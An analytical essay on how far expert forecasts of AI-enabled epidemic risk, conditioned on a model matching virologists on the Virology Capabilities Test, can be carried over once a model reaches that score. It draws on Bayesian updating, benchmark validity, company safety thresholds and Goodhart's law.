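# Do risk estimates tied to an AI test score still hold once the score is reached?

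## What a risk estimate tied to a test score is

Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence often estimate how likely the harm would be if a model reached a certain test score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports median estimates from biology and biosecurity experts. They put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matches expert virologists on a certain test. Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so within months of the survey.

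When a model reaches the score, the survey alone does not show that the risk is now 1.5% a year. The experts gave that figure in advance, about a situation they had to imagine, and the way the model met the condition may or may not resemble what they had in mind. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that recent developments "could mean that human-caused pandemics are five times more likely" than a year earlier. That may be right, but it does not follow from the survey alone.

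### Benchmarks, baselines and uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The benchmark in the example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on working out why a virology experiment went wrong. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so benchmark makers usually also give the test to specialists, whose result is called the expert baseline.

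Expert baselines for the same test can differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 of 279 VCT questions that require no images. The condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey used the performance of the best of five teams of virologists on the test as its threshold. A model could score well above 21.1%, and be truthfully described in a press release as better than the experts, but still fall short of that team.

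The ability a test is meant to measure is called the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, separates the phenomenon of interest, the tasks that stand in for it and the metric that turns answers into a number. For the VCT, the phenomenon is practical skill in the virology laboratory, the tasks are written questions, and the metric is the share of correct answers. The score can misrepresent the skill if the tasks are a poor stand-in for it or if the metric doesn't capture performance on them well. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. A written test of laboratory troubleshooting doesn't use them either, since it doesn't require handling a cell culture.

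Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than without it, whereas a benchmark score measures the model's own answers. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices. The novices had eight weeks, the necessary materials and very little instruction. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. If one group does clearly better in such a trial, the models are the likely reason, because the groups don't otherwise differ systematically.

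### What the percentages mean

A conditional probability is the chance of one event assuming that another has happened. For example, the probability of an epidemic given the bar, written P(epidemic | bar), considers only the ways the next few years might go in which at least one model reaches the bar. It is the share of those futures that contain an epidemic, with each future weighted by how likely it is. A conditional risk estimate is a conditional probability of some harm, assuming a stated result such as a test score.

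The 0.3% is a different sort of number from the 1.5%. The experts gave it with no assumption either way, so it is an average over futures with the bar reached and futures without:

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic | bar) × P(bar) + P(epidemic | no bar) × P(no bar)

Suppose a single forecaster holds both figures and gives the bar a 10% chance of being reached by early 2026, the date in the survey's condition. Then 0.3% = 1.5% × 0.1 + x × 0.9, and x, the risk in futures without the bar, comes to about 0.17%. For this person the two kinds of future differ ninefold, where the headline figures suggest fivefold. The same sum sets a limit. Nobody can consistently hold 0.3% and 1.5% together while giving the bar more than a one-in-five chance, because the futures with the bar would already use up more than the whole 0.3%. (Group medians need not obey this exactly, since a different person may sit in the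 middle on each question.)

So the lower figure, 0.3%, is partly based on the expectation that models probably wouldn't reach the score for a while. If a model reaches it early, the 0.3% needs to be reconsidered as much as the 1.5% does.

### A sign of risk and a cause of risk

The sentence about the virologists could mean at least three things, some of which commit the speaker to much more than others.

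Taken literally, the sentence states a correlation: the risk is higher in futures where a model reaches the score. If a model matched top virologists by early 2026, AI advanced quickly, so other models, including some with weak safeguards, have probably also improved and gained users. An expert could raise a forecast for these reasons even if they thought the virology test itself was unimportant.

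Reaching the score does not itself cause the risk. Deleting the benchmark would make nobody safer, and training a model on a leaked answer key would raise its score without making it more useful in a laboratory. People sometimes treat the announcement of a score as the moment the danger rose. If the danger did rise, it rose when people got access to a model with the relevant ability, possibly months before anyone ran the test.

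Most forecasters presumably mean that reaching the score is a sign of an ability, and that the ability causes the risk. A model that can work out why a virologist's experiment failed can perhaps do the same for a novice, and good advice might get the novice past an obstacle that now stops most people. This reasoning fails if the score overstates the ability. It also fails if the ability is real but makes little difference to the risk because a different obstacle stops people.

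The distinction also affects how to respond to a high score. If the ability causes the risk, safeguards that keep attackers from using it reduce the risk without changing the benchmark score. The experts in the 2025 survey seem to have reasoned this way, since they cut their forecasts sharply when asked to assume such safeguards.

A proxy for risk can work well for years and then become unreliable. This has happened with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, explains that compute was a convenient proxy because models trained with more of it tended to be more capable. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.) Better algorithms then made it possible to get more capability from less compute. A compute limit may now miss a small dangerous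 model and flag a large harmless one, so the Forum recommends it as a first filter at most. The Forum also calls capabilities an "indirect proxy for risk". A benchmark score is a proxy for capability, so it is one step further removed from risk.

### Surveys, risk models and company thresholds

The most direct way to get a conditional risk estimate is to ask people who know the field for a probability, then ask them again under an assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Parry and colleagues did it with 77 people, but their assumption was a hypothetical trial result. They asked what the risk in 2028 would be if a repeat of the Active Site study found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% when the assumed success rate was 50%.

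A fivefold improvement in hands-on work moved one panel's estimate less than a written test score moved the other's, which is a little odd. The comparison is loose, because the panels differed and Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that the experts in the earlier survey may have read a great deal into the VCT. This is hard to confirm or rule out with a survey, because respondents don't state the reasoning that connects the score to the epidemic.

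*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a quantitative risk model to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The calculation starts with the number of people at each level of training. It then accounts for the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. A sixth figure, for deaths, converts the probability into expected harm.

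In Righetti's model, AI changes the estimates at particular steps. Suppose it enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The pool of people who could engineer a virus grows from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The pool grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups in which Righetti expects a smaller share to attempt an attack. A reader who disagrees with the estimate at one step can change it.

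The output is still very uncertain. Righetti's 90% ranges overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI assistance and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates, at 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's condition is based on a randomized trial for the laboratory part and an expert panel's judgment of the attack plans, not on a quiz score. Someone who has only a VCT result must guess how much uplift it implies before using it in this model, and that guess may affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

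AI companies also make conditional statements about risk, usually without a number. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company is to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), and more than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

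That wording contains no probability, but it implies a conditional estimate that the risk is too high to accept if a model has this ability and the company adds no new safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) interprets Anthropic's earlier thresholds similarly, as the upper limit of the risk the company considers acceptable under its existing safeguards.

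The level of risk that counts as too high is mostly unsettled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but the likelihood of harm is harder to quantify. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures. Frontier AI has no such data, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that when developers do have numbers, they often get them by consulting experts. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* argues that a direct limit on risk would be more principled than a limit on capability. That seems right, but applying such a limit would still require an estimate of the risk.

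Thresholds also differ from the survey question in that they tend to name an ability without specifying the test. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a "critical capability level" is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The company uses separate tests, called early warning evaluations, to judge how close a model is to that level, and sets an alert threshold slightly below it to prompt a closer look in time. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

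Anyone can look up whether a model met the bar on the VCT, but it is hard to know what that means, whereas a capability threshold spells out its meaning but it is hard to know whether a model has reached it. Anthropic (2026) described having this difficulty with biology when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not think the tests made a strong case that the risk was high. A company can also declare a threshold met without pointing to current test results. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did this in November 2026 because of the progress it expected from future models.

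Added risk also depends on the baseline, so the same model can add a lot of risk against one baseline and very little against another. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. The experts' 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 that already included the effects of whatever AI they expected by then.

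Someone holding an old estimate when a model reaches the score therefore has several things to check, in order, before writing down a new number. The first is what the forecasters assumed, and whether their figure is still valid under probability theory now that the condition has been met. The next is how the model got its score, since general improvement and training aimed at the test can produce the same number, and whether people working at a laboratory bench do any better with the model's help. If the figure came from a risk model, they also need to check how benchmark results enter the calculation. If a company's threshold is at issue, they need to check how the company decided that the model had reached it, and whether the definition had changed.

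## Read what the experts were asked: the 2025 forecast on biological risk

The 0.3% and 1.5% figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025. Luca Righetti also built the bioterrorism model in the previous section. Another co-author, Seth Donoughe, works at SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit that created the VCT.

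### Who answered, and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The 46 experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, think-tank researchers, and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. The Institute reports that 27 experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others in one of the two. Most had a doctorate. The Institute invited the 22 superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

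The researchers approached about 1,500 experts and warned them that the survey would take 5 to 15 hours. About 3% finished it. People willing to spend that long, unpaid, thinking about AI and epidemics probably find the subject more pressing than those who weren't, and recruiting at AI-biosecurity workshops adds to this bias. The percentages could therefore be too high. The fivefold ratio between them may be less affected, since the same people gave both figures, but people already worried about AI might also react more strongly to news of a capable model.

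Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave the estimate again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do. Some scenarios supposed a test result, such as matching virologists on the VCT or doing well on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Others supposed a practical effect, such as AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. These are the experts' median answers:

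| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| A model matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, while 1.5% means one about every 67 years. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the difference of 1.2 percentage points comes to 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is a minimum, because the question covered epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

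A median is the middle answer, and half the panel may be far from it. The Institute charts the medians with 95% confidence intervals, but these show how precisely the median is estimated from 46 people, not how much the 46 disagree. A median can be fairly well measured even when the answers differ a hundredfold. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, where the median was also 0.3%, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. That was a different panel answering a slightly different question, but the 2025 experts probably didn't agree closely either. The Institute's summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar and gives no separate figures for them.

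The second and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile. If half of non-experts could make live influenza virus with AI help, one of the main obstacles to an attack would largely be gone. A high score on a written test is only indirect evidence that this obstacle is weakening, yet the experts put the risk at least as high after the test result. With so few respondents, the gap between 1.25% and 1.5% may be noise, but even equal figures would be odd. Perhaps the experts took the VCT result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, or thought that a model this good would help skilled attackers as well as novices. In either case, the 1.5% would depend on more than the test.

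### What the 0.4% assumed

The Institute asked about safeguards only in the influenza scenarios. One set of measures would require developers of frontier models to keep the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) private and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Under the other measure, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. With both in place, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, eliminating about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

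The Institute's list of results mentions jailbreak protections and screening in its summary of this finding but leaves out keeping model weights private. Someone who reads only that list could think the experts thought jailbreak protections and a screening law were enough. TIME noted that, in mid-2025, the companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences customers sent them.

TIME also wrote that the safeguards could bring the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic" down to 0.4%. But that figure is for the influenza scenario, and it covers every human-caused epidemic, with or without AI. The article gives the 1.5% for the virology test and doesn't mention the influenza scenario, so a reader would probably connect the two figures. The experts might well have given a similar figure for the virology test scenario with safeguards, but the published medians don't include one.

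### The virology test and the o3 result

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was written. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. They submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, in which they described an experiment and asked what had gone wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image. The 2026 Beam report used a version with 279 questions, so scores from different years may not be strictly comparable.

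Each virologist in the human baseline answered only questions on the methods they had named as their strengths, and the average score was still 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions.

A score of 22.1% looks very low for specialists working in their own area. SecureBio explains that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem, and that individual experts matched this consensus less often than expected. Models were trained on a great deal of virologists' writing, so they may be reproducing something like the average view of the field, which SecureBio compares to asking many colleagues for advice. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, so the key may sometimes be wrong.

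This matters because the survey's threshold was matching the best of five teams. Virologists who work together can correct each other and move towards the consensus, so that team should be harder to match than a typical individual. Beating 94% of individuals therefore didn't settle whether o3 had met the threshold. The forecasts prompted Williams and colleagues to test this in a separate study, which found that models had already crossed it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked with SecureBio on the comparison, dates o3's result to April 2025. TIME's article leaves out the team comparison. It reports that AI systems can outperform "PhD-level virologists" and concludes that they can do what the forecasters had warned about.

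The choice of threshold made a large difference to when the condition was met. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median individual virologist. If the survey had used that threshold, the condition would have been met about ten months before the first expert answered. The survey used the team as its threshold, and o3 met it about two months after the last expert answered.

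Most respondents had expected this result to come after 2030. They didn't know that Donoughe was already testing models on the VCT while they filled in the survey, which helps because nobody could shape an answer around a known result. But most of them also misjudged the technology of the day. An expert who expected the result in the 2030s and had to suppose it by early 2026 would naturally imagine that AI had sped up a great deal. In fact, models had been fairly good at this kind of question for a year without the experts noticing. That gives less reason than a real speed-up would to think that everything else about AI has also moved ahead of schedule.

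The Institute judges that another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on the long-form questions, has "likely" been met. The summary includes no risk estimate for when a model meets both conditions, and adding the two increases together would count much of the same risk twice.

### Fixed details

The VCT condition is more precise than most statements about AI risk. It specified the test, the opponent (the best of five teams of virologists) and the date (the first quarter of 2026), so the Institute could check within months whether a model had met it. The outcome also had a specified year and minimum number of deaths.

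The Institute's text refers to a model *matching* the top team, but its chart of the timing forecasts refers to AI *outperforming* the team. A tie would satisfy only the first wording. This difference probably matters little for the VCT now, because SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that beat every individual expert on the full test, but it would matter a lot to anyone scoring the timing forecasts from 2025.

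The date is also ambiguous. One caption in the Institute's article describes the evaluation as "performed" in the first quarter of 2026, but the same caption in the Forecasting Research Institute's memo of the same title describes the results as "achieved" then. If only the evaluation has to take place in that quarter, a model from 2025 can satisfy the condition, and o3's early result fits. If the breakthrough has to come in that quarter, o3 was almost a year too early. Early success leaves more time before 2028 for the ability to spread to cheaper models, but also for companies and governments to respond, so it isn't obvious whether a careful forecaster should raise or lower the risk estimate.

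The Institute's summary of the 2025 study does not define "human-caused". Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. Suppose an expert also counted both, and attributed 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% to accidents that AI would hardly affect. For that expert, the rise to 1.5% would mean the risk of a deliberate epidemic went from 0.1% to 1.3%, a thirteenfold increase.

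Press coverage loses more of these details. TIME described medians as the views of the "average" respondent, replaced the year 2028 with "any given year", and called the epidemic a pandemic. Anyone relying on the 1.5% should use the question as worded in the full study, because the short versions disagree on points that affect the answer.

### Details the condition left open

As the Institute summarises it, the condition concerns a model's score and leaves out nearly everything about the model's release and use. Each expert had to fill in at least the following, probably without noticing some of them:

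- How the model reached the score. An expert would probably picture a model that had become better at biology in general, but training on similar questions could also raise the result.
- Who can use the model. It might be on sale to anyone, or available only to approved researchers, or still inside the company that made it.
- What it costs to run. An attacker who needs months of advice may be able to afford one model and not another with the same score.
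- Whether the weights are open. If anyone can download the model, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it.
- Which safeguards are active. A model may answer troubleshooting questions during a test and refuse similar ones from the public.
- How the test was run. The VCT works with either multiple-choice or open-ended answers, and a model may or may not have web search.
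- What the user already knows. A person has to get fairly far into an experiment before they can describe how it failed.

On the last of these, SecureBio accepts that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough into an experiment to get stuck. That is plausible, but the VCT doesn't test it, because its questions start after the experiment has gone wrong.

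Even people with access to a capable model may not use it. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. An attacker might adopt the technology faster than a busy scientist would, but a forecaster still has to guess how fast.

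The influenza questions give a rough idea of how much one of these gaps can matter. The experts' median was about a third as high when the question included the safeguards and the screening as when it left them out. When a question doesn't mention safeguards, a forecaster may assume that there are none, or may average over futures with and without them. Suppose two forecasters both answer 1.25%. The first assumes no safeguards, so 1.25% is their estimate of the risk without them. The second gives the full set of measures an even chance of being in place and puts the risk with them at 0.4%. The second forecaster's estimate of the risk without them must then be 2.1%, because the average of 2.1% and 0.4% is 1.25%. That is about 1.7 times the first forecaster's estimate, even though they gave the same answer. The VCT question has the same ambiguity, and the experts gave no second figure that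 would help resolve it.

Righetti's risk model has a fuller condition, which specifies who gets the help, what they can now do and how anyone would know. Its estimate of 1.0% a year applies "absent further mitigations", so it assumes no added safeguards. The attackers are individuals or groups of up to five who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation.

Righetti also defines the outcome differently. The definition is broader than the survey's because it counts epidemics from 10,000 deaths, a tenth of the survey's minimum, but narrower because it counts only those caused by a lone attacker or tiny group. Righetti's 1.0% and the experts' 1.5% therefore can't be used to check each other without first adjusting for both differences.

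Even with the condition spelled out, the link between the test score and real harm remains uncertain. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, called it "an open question" how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk. They wrote this a year after the survey closed, and Donoughe had worked on both the test and the forecast. When the results came out, the Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted.

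## When a conditional probability may be carried over

Let R stand for the epidemic in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and S for a model matching the top team of virologists on the VCT. The experts' median estimate of P(R | S) was 1.5%. Under the standard rule, given in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012), a forecaster who learns S and nothing else relevant should set their new probability for R equal to their old P(R | S). A bookmaker who knew that someone planned to break this rule could sell them a set of bets that would lose them money whatever happened.

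So an expert who put the risk at 1.5% if a model met the bar, and then learned only that one had, should now put the risk at 1.5%. In practice, experts always also learn the model's name, its developer and the date, and often its price and something about its safeguards. They also get other evidence, such as the Active Site trial, in which novices with language models did no better than novices without them. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after that trial. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

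### Total evidence and rigidity

Under the requirement of total evidence, people should condition on everything they have learned, not just a selected part of it. If E stands for everything the forecaster has learned besides S, the forecaster needs P(R | S and E). The survey gives only P(R | S), which could be higher or lower.

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey works out when a forecaster can use the old P(R | S) as the new probability of R. The forecaster must now be certain of S, and the news must have left P(R | S) itself unchanged. Philosophers call the second condition rigidity. Forecasters can check it by asking, for each new fact, whether they would have given a different P(R | S) if they had known that fact beforehand. The model's name probably wouldn't have mattered, but learning that its developer had trained it on thousands of similar questions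 probably would have. This test makes rigidity useful even though the condition looks circular, since it lets forecasters keep an old conditional probability provided that it hasn't changed.

Jeffrey also has a formula for people who aren't certain. Someone is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and thinks the reader is equally likely to be Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. After hearing the voice they are 90% sure it is Gielgud, though they couldn't say which features of the voice persuaded them. They can still work out new probabilities for other things, by averaging their old conditional probabilities with the new weights. For the VCT, this gives:

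new P(R) = new P(S) × old P(R | S) + new P(not S) × old P(R | not S)

This is useful because the survey's wording leaves some doubt about whether a result from 2025 counts. The forecaster in the first section gave a 10% chance that the bar would be met, and so put the risk if it wasn't at about 0.17%. If they are now 90% sure that o3 met it, their new estimate is 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.17%, or about 1.37%. A little doubt about whether a model met the bar therefore changes the estimate only slightly, while doubt about what its success means can change it much more.

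### How the news arrived

The way information reaches someone can also be evidence, as the Monty Hall problem shows. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. If the contestant conditions only on the car not being behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely to have it.

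If the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1. Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that being told something can give more information than the fact that it is true. The host never opens the contestant's door or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host chooses at random between doors 2 and 3, and so opens door 3 only half the time. Door 1 therefore keeps its original chance of one in three.

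The answer changes if the host behaves differently, even though the contestant sees the same goat. A host who avoids door 3 whenever possible would open it only if the car were behind door 2, so the car could not be behind door 1. If the host had forgotten where the car was and revealed a goat by luck, the car would be equally likely to be behind either remaining door.

Conditioning on a fact alone works only if news of it was equally likely to arrive in every situation where the fact is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. It could easily fail for test scores. A company that has trained a model to do well on a test will run the test and announce the result, while a company whose model has become good at biology in general may not run it for months. The first announcements would then come disproportionately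 from companies that had trained for the test.

Choosing a condition after the results are in causes a similar problem. Someone who quotes the risk estimates for the one or two of the survey's thirteen scenarios that have come true leaves out what is known about the others. An expert who assumed the VCT result would presumably have given some weight to futures in which AI also enabled many non-experts to make influenza virus. Evidence that this hasn't happened should lower the estimate.

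The statistician Glenn Shafer has argued since 1985 that conditioning is strictly legitimate only with a protocol, a set of rules fixed in advance for what one might learn and when. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he warns that people who condition on whatever comes along may be open to manipulation by whoever supplies the information. Bayesians usually answer that one should condition on everything one learns, including the fact that one learned it. In *Comment* (2021), Shafer replies that this requires a probability model of one's entire learning process, which often nobody can provide. I doubt any respondent had such a model for news about the VCT.

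Shafer's earlier article is less strict about ordinary cases. It accepts that conditioning can be persuasive without a protocol if neither the people supplying the information nor the person choosing what to condition on has a systematic bias. The o3 result does fairly well by this standard, because the forecasts prompted the researchers to compare models with the virologist teams. A score in a company's announcement is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* covers eight notable developers and finds that, apart from publicly described benchmarks, their methods and results are often very opaque. Epoch AI suggests the developers may be withholding details to avoid spreading hazardous information. That is a decent reason, but outsiders still can't tell how the score came about.

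### Splitting the estimate by route

A model can reach the bar by various routes, such as general improvement, narrow training on the test's type of question, contamination (test answers in its training data) or added tools. If r stands for a route, and the list covers every possibility without overlap, then:

P(R | S) = the sum over all routes r of P(r | S) × P(R | S and r)

In words, the conditional risk estimate is an average of the risk by each route, weighted by how likely that route is if a model reaches the bar. The numbers below are invented, because the survey has no figures by route. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model that matches the virologists will have done so through general improvement with 90% probability, and through narrow training with 10%. They put the risk at 1.6% in the first case and 0.6% in the second:

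0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 1.44% + 0.06% = 1.5%

If they then learn that the developer used narrow training, their estimate should fall to 0.6%. This is consistent with their earlier views, because the 1.5% was a weighted average that gave the 0.6% a small weight, and the 0.6% now gets all the weight.

Jeffrey's formula covers the cases in between. Rigidity has failed for S as a whole, but it may still hold for each route separately, so the forecaster can keep the 1.6% and the 0.6% and change only the weights. If the evidence makes the two routes equally likely, the estimate becomes 1.1%. The formula also gives the size of the announcement effect. Suppose companies always announce a success that came from narrow training, but announce only half of those that came from general improvement. Hearing an announcement then raises the probability of narrow training from 10% to about 18%. The estimate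 falls only to about 1.4%, so selective announcements alone don't justify a large discount here.

The route to the score can also raise the risk. Suppose another forecaster gives a 95% probability that the score will be reached by a costly new model that its developer keeps under control, with a risk of 1.4%. The forecaster gives the other 5% to a cheap set of added tools that brings ordinary downloadable models up to the score. The risk is then 3.4%, because many models would gain the ability at once and no company could withdraw it. The average is again 1.5% (0.95 × 1.4% + 0.05 × 3.4% = 1.33% + 0.17%). If the cheap tools turn out to be the route, the estimate more than doubles, to 3.4%.

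In both examples, the estimate hardly changes unless the score is reached by an unexpected route, in which case it changes a lot. If a forecaster knows nothing about the route, the right estimate must still lie between their lowest and highest estimates for the separate routes.

This only works for routes the forecaster thought of. Shafer's 2021 article describes a distinction the mathematician Felix Hausdorff drew in 1901, between learning which of several possibilities is true and learning that there were more possibilities than anyone had realised. If a model reaches the score in a way nobody had considered, the forecaster has no earlier estimate to give weight to and has to make a new judgment.

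### Checking that the figures fit together

Before carrying an estimate over, it is worth checking that the forecaster could consistently have held it. The one-in-five limit in the first section follows from a general rule, that the overall risk can't be smaller than the part from futures with the bar:

P(R) ≥ P(R | S) × P(S), and therefore P(S) ≤ P(R) / P(R | S)

For the survey's figures, the limit is 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%.

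Forecasters should put the chance that a model reached the bar by early 2026 below 20%. A figure of 20% would mean that an epidemic could happen in 2028 only if the bar had been reached by then, but laboratories can have accidents without AI. A forecaster who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.2% or more even if the bar isn't reached can give at most about an 8% chance of reaching it. Most participants expected a model to reach the bar only after 2030, so such low figures are at least consistent with the survey.

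Suppose instead that someone gave the same 0.3% and 1.5% but also thought the bar had an even chance of being reached. These three numbers are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. If they keep the other two, they have to lower the 1.5% to 0.6% or less. Probability theory doesn't tell them which number to change, so they can't just carry the 1.5% over. Numbers that pass the check are consistent, but they could still all be badly wrong.

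The check applies to one person's beliefs, and the 0.3% and 1.5% are medians for a group. In this invented panel, each forecaster is perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | Chance of the bar | Risk with the bar | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| C | 50% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.00% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

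The medians fail the check, because 50% of 1.5% is 0.75%, more than double the median overall risk of 0.30%. The 0.30% comes from A and the 1.5% from B. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) discuss rules for combining the opinions of people who disagree, and the conditions they list include that the results should obey the laws of probability and respect conditioning. Taking the median of each question separately doesn't guarantee that the results will meet either condition.

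The rule for carrying an estimate over doesn't have this problem. If A, B and C all learn S and nothing else, each adopts their own earlier estimate of the risk given S, and the new median is 1.5%. A published median can therefore be carried over on the same terms as one person's estimate, even if it is inconsistent with the other medians.

### Goodhart's law

A score can also lose its meaning because people try to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a measure can spoil its relationship with what it stands for. Here the measure is the VCT score, and it stands for practical skill at solving virology problems.

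In the regressional form, the score is skill plus some random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between models' scores, a model that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points above average in skill. This effect is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but it doesn't break the link between score and risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat because a forecaster can correct for it with Bayesian reasoning. An expert could already have made this correction when giving the 1.5% estimate.

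The extremal form is harder to foresee. A relationship that holds over the usual range of scores may not hold far outside it, just as a wind gauge may give false readings in winds stronger than it was designed for. Virologists who do well on the VCT may well be good at lab work, but that is little evidence about a language model that outscores all of them. The relationship may fail even if no one has done anything wrong, and it is hard to predict whether the score would then overstate or understate the danger.

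Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the score or on whatever produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The pupils' marks go up on two different tests, but their marks on one are now a weaker guide to their marks on the other. A teacher who simply changes the grades makes them useless as a measure of learning. Narrow training resembles teaching test-taking, while contamination resembles changing the grades. Contamination breaks the link between score and ability to the extent that leaked answers explain the score. Narrow training may preserve some of that link, since a model trained on virology questions probably learns some virology.

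The adversarial form involves someone else with their own aims. In the usual example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A developer that wants a good headline has a reason to push a score up. If a high score would oblige it to add expensive safeguards, it has a reason to keep the score down, and a model could then be dangerous without reaching the threshold. Either incentive can break the link between score and risk. It also gives whoever supplies the score an interest in the result, which is what worried Shafer.

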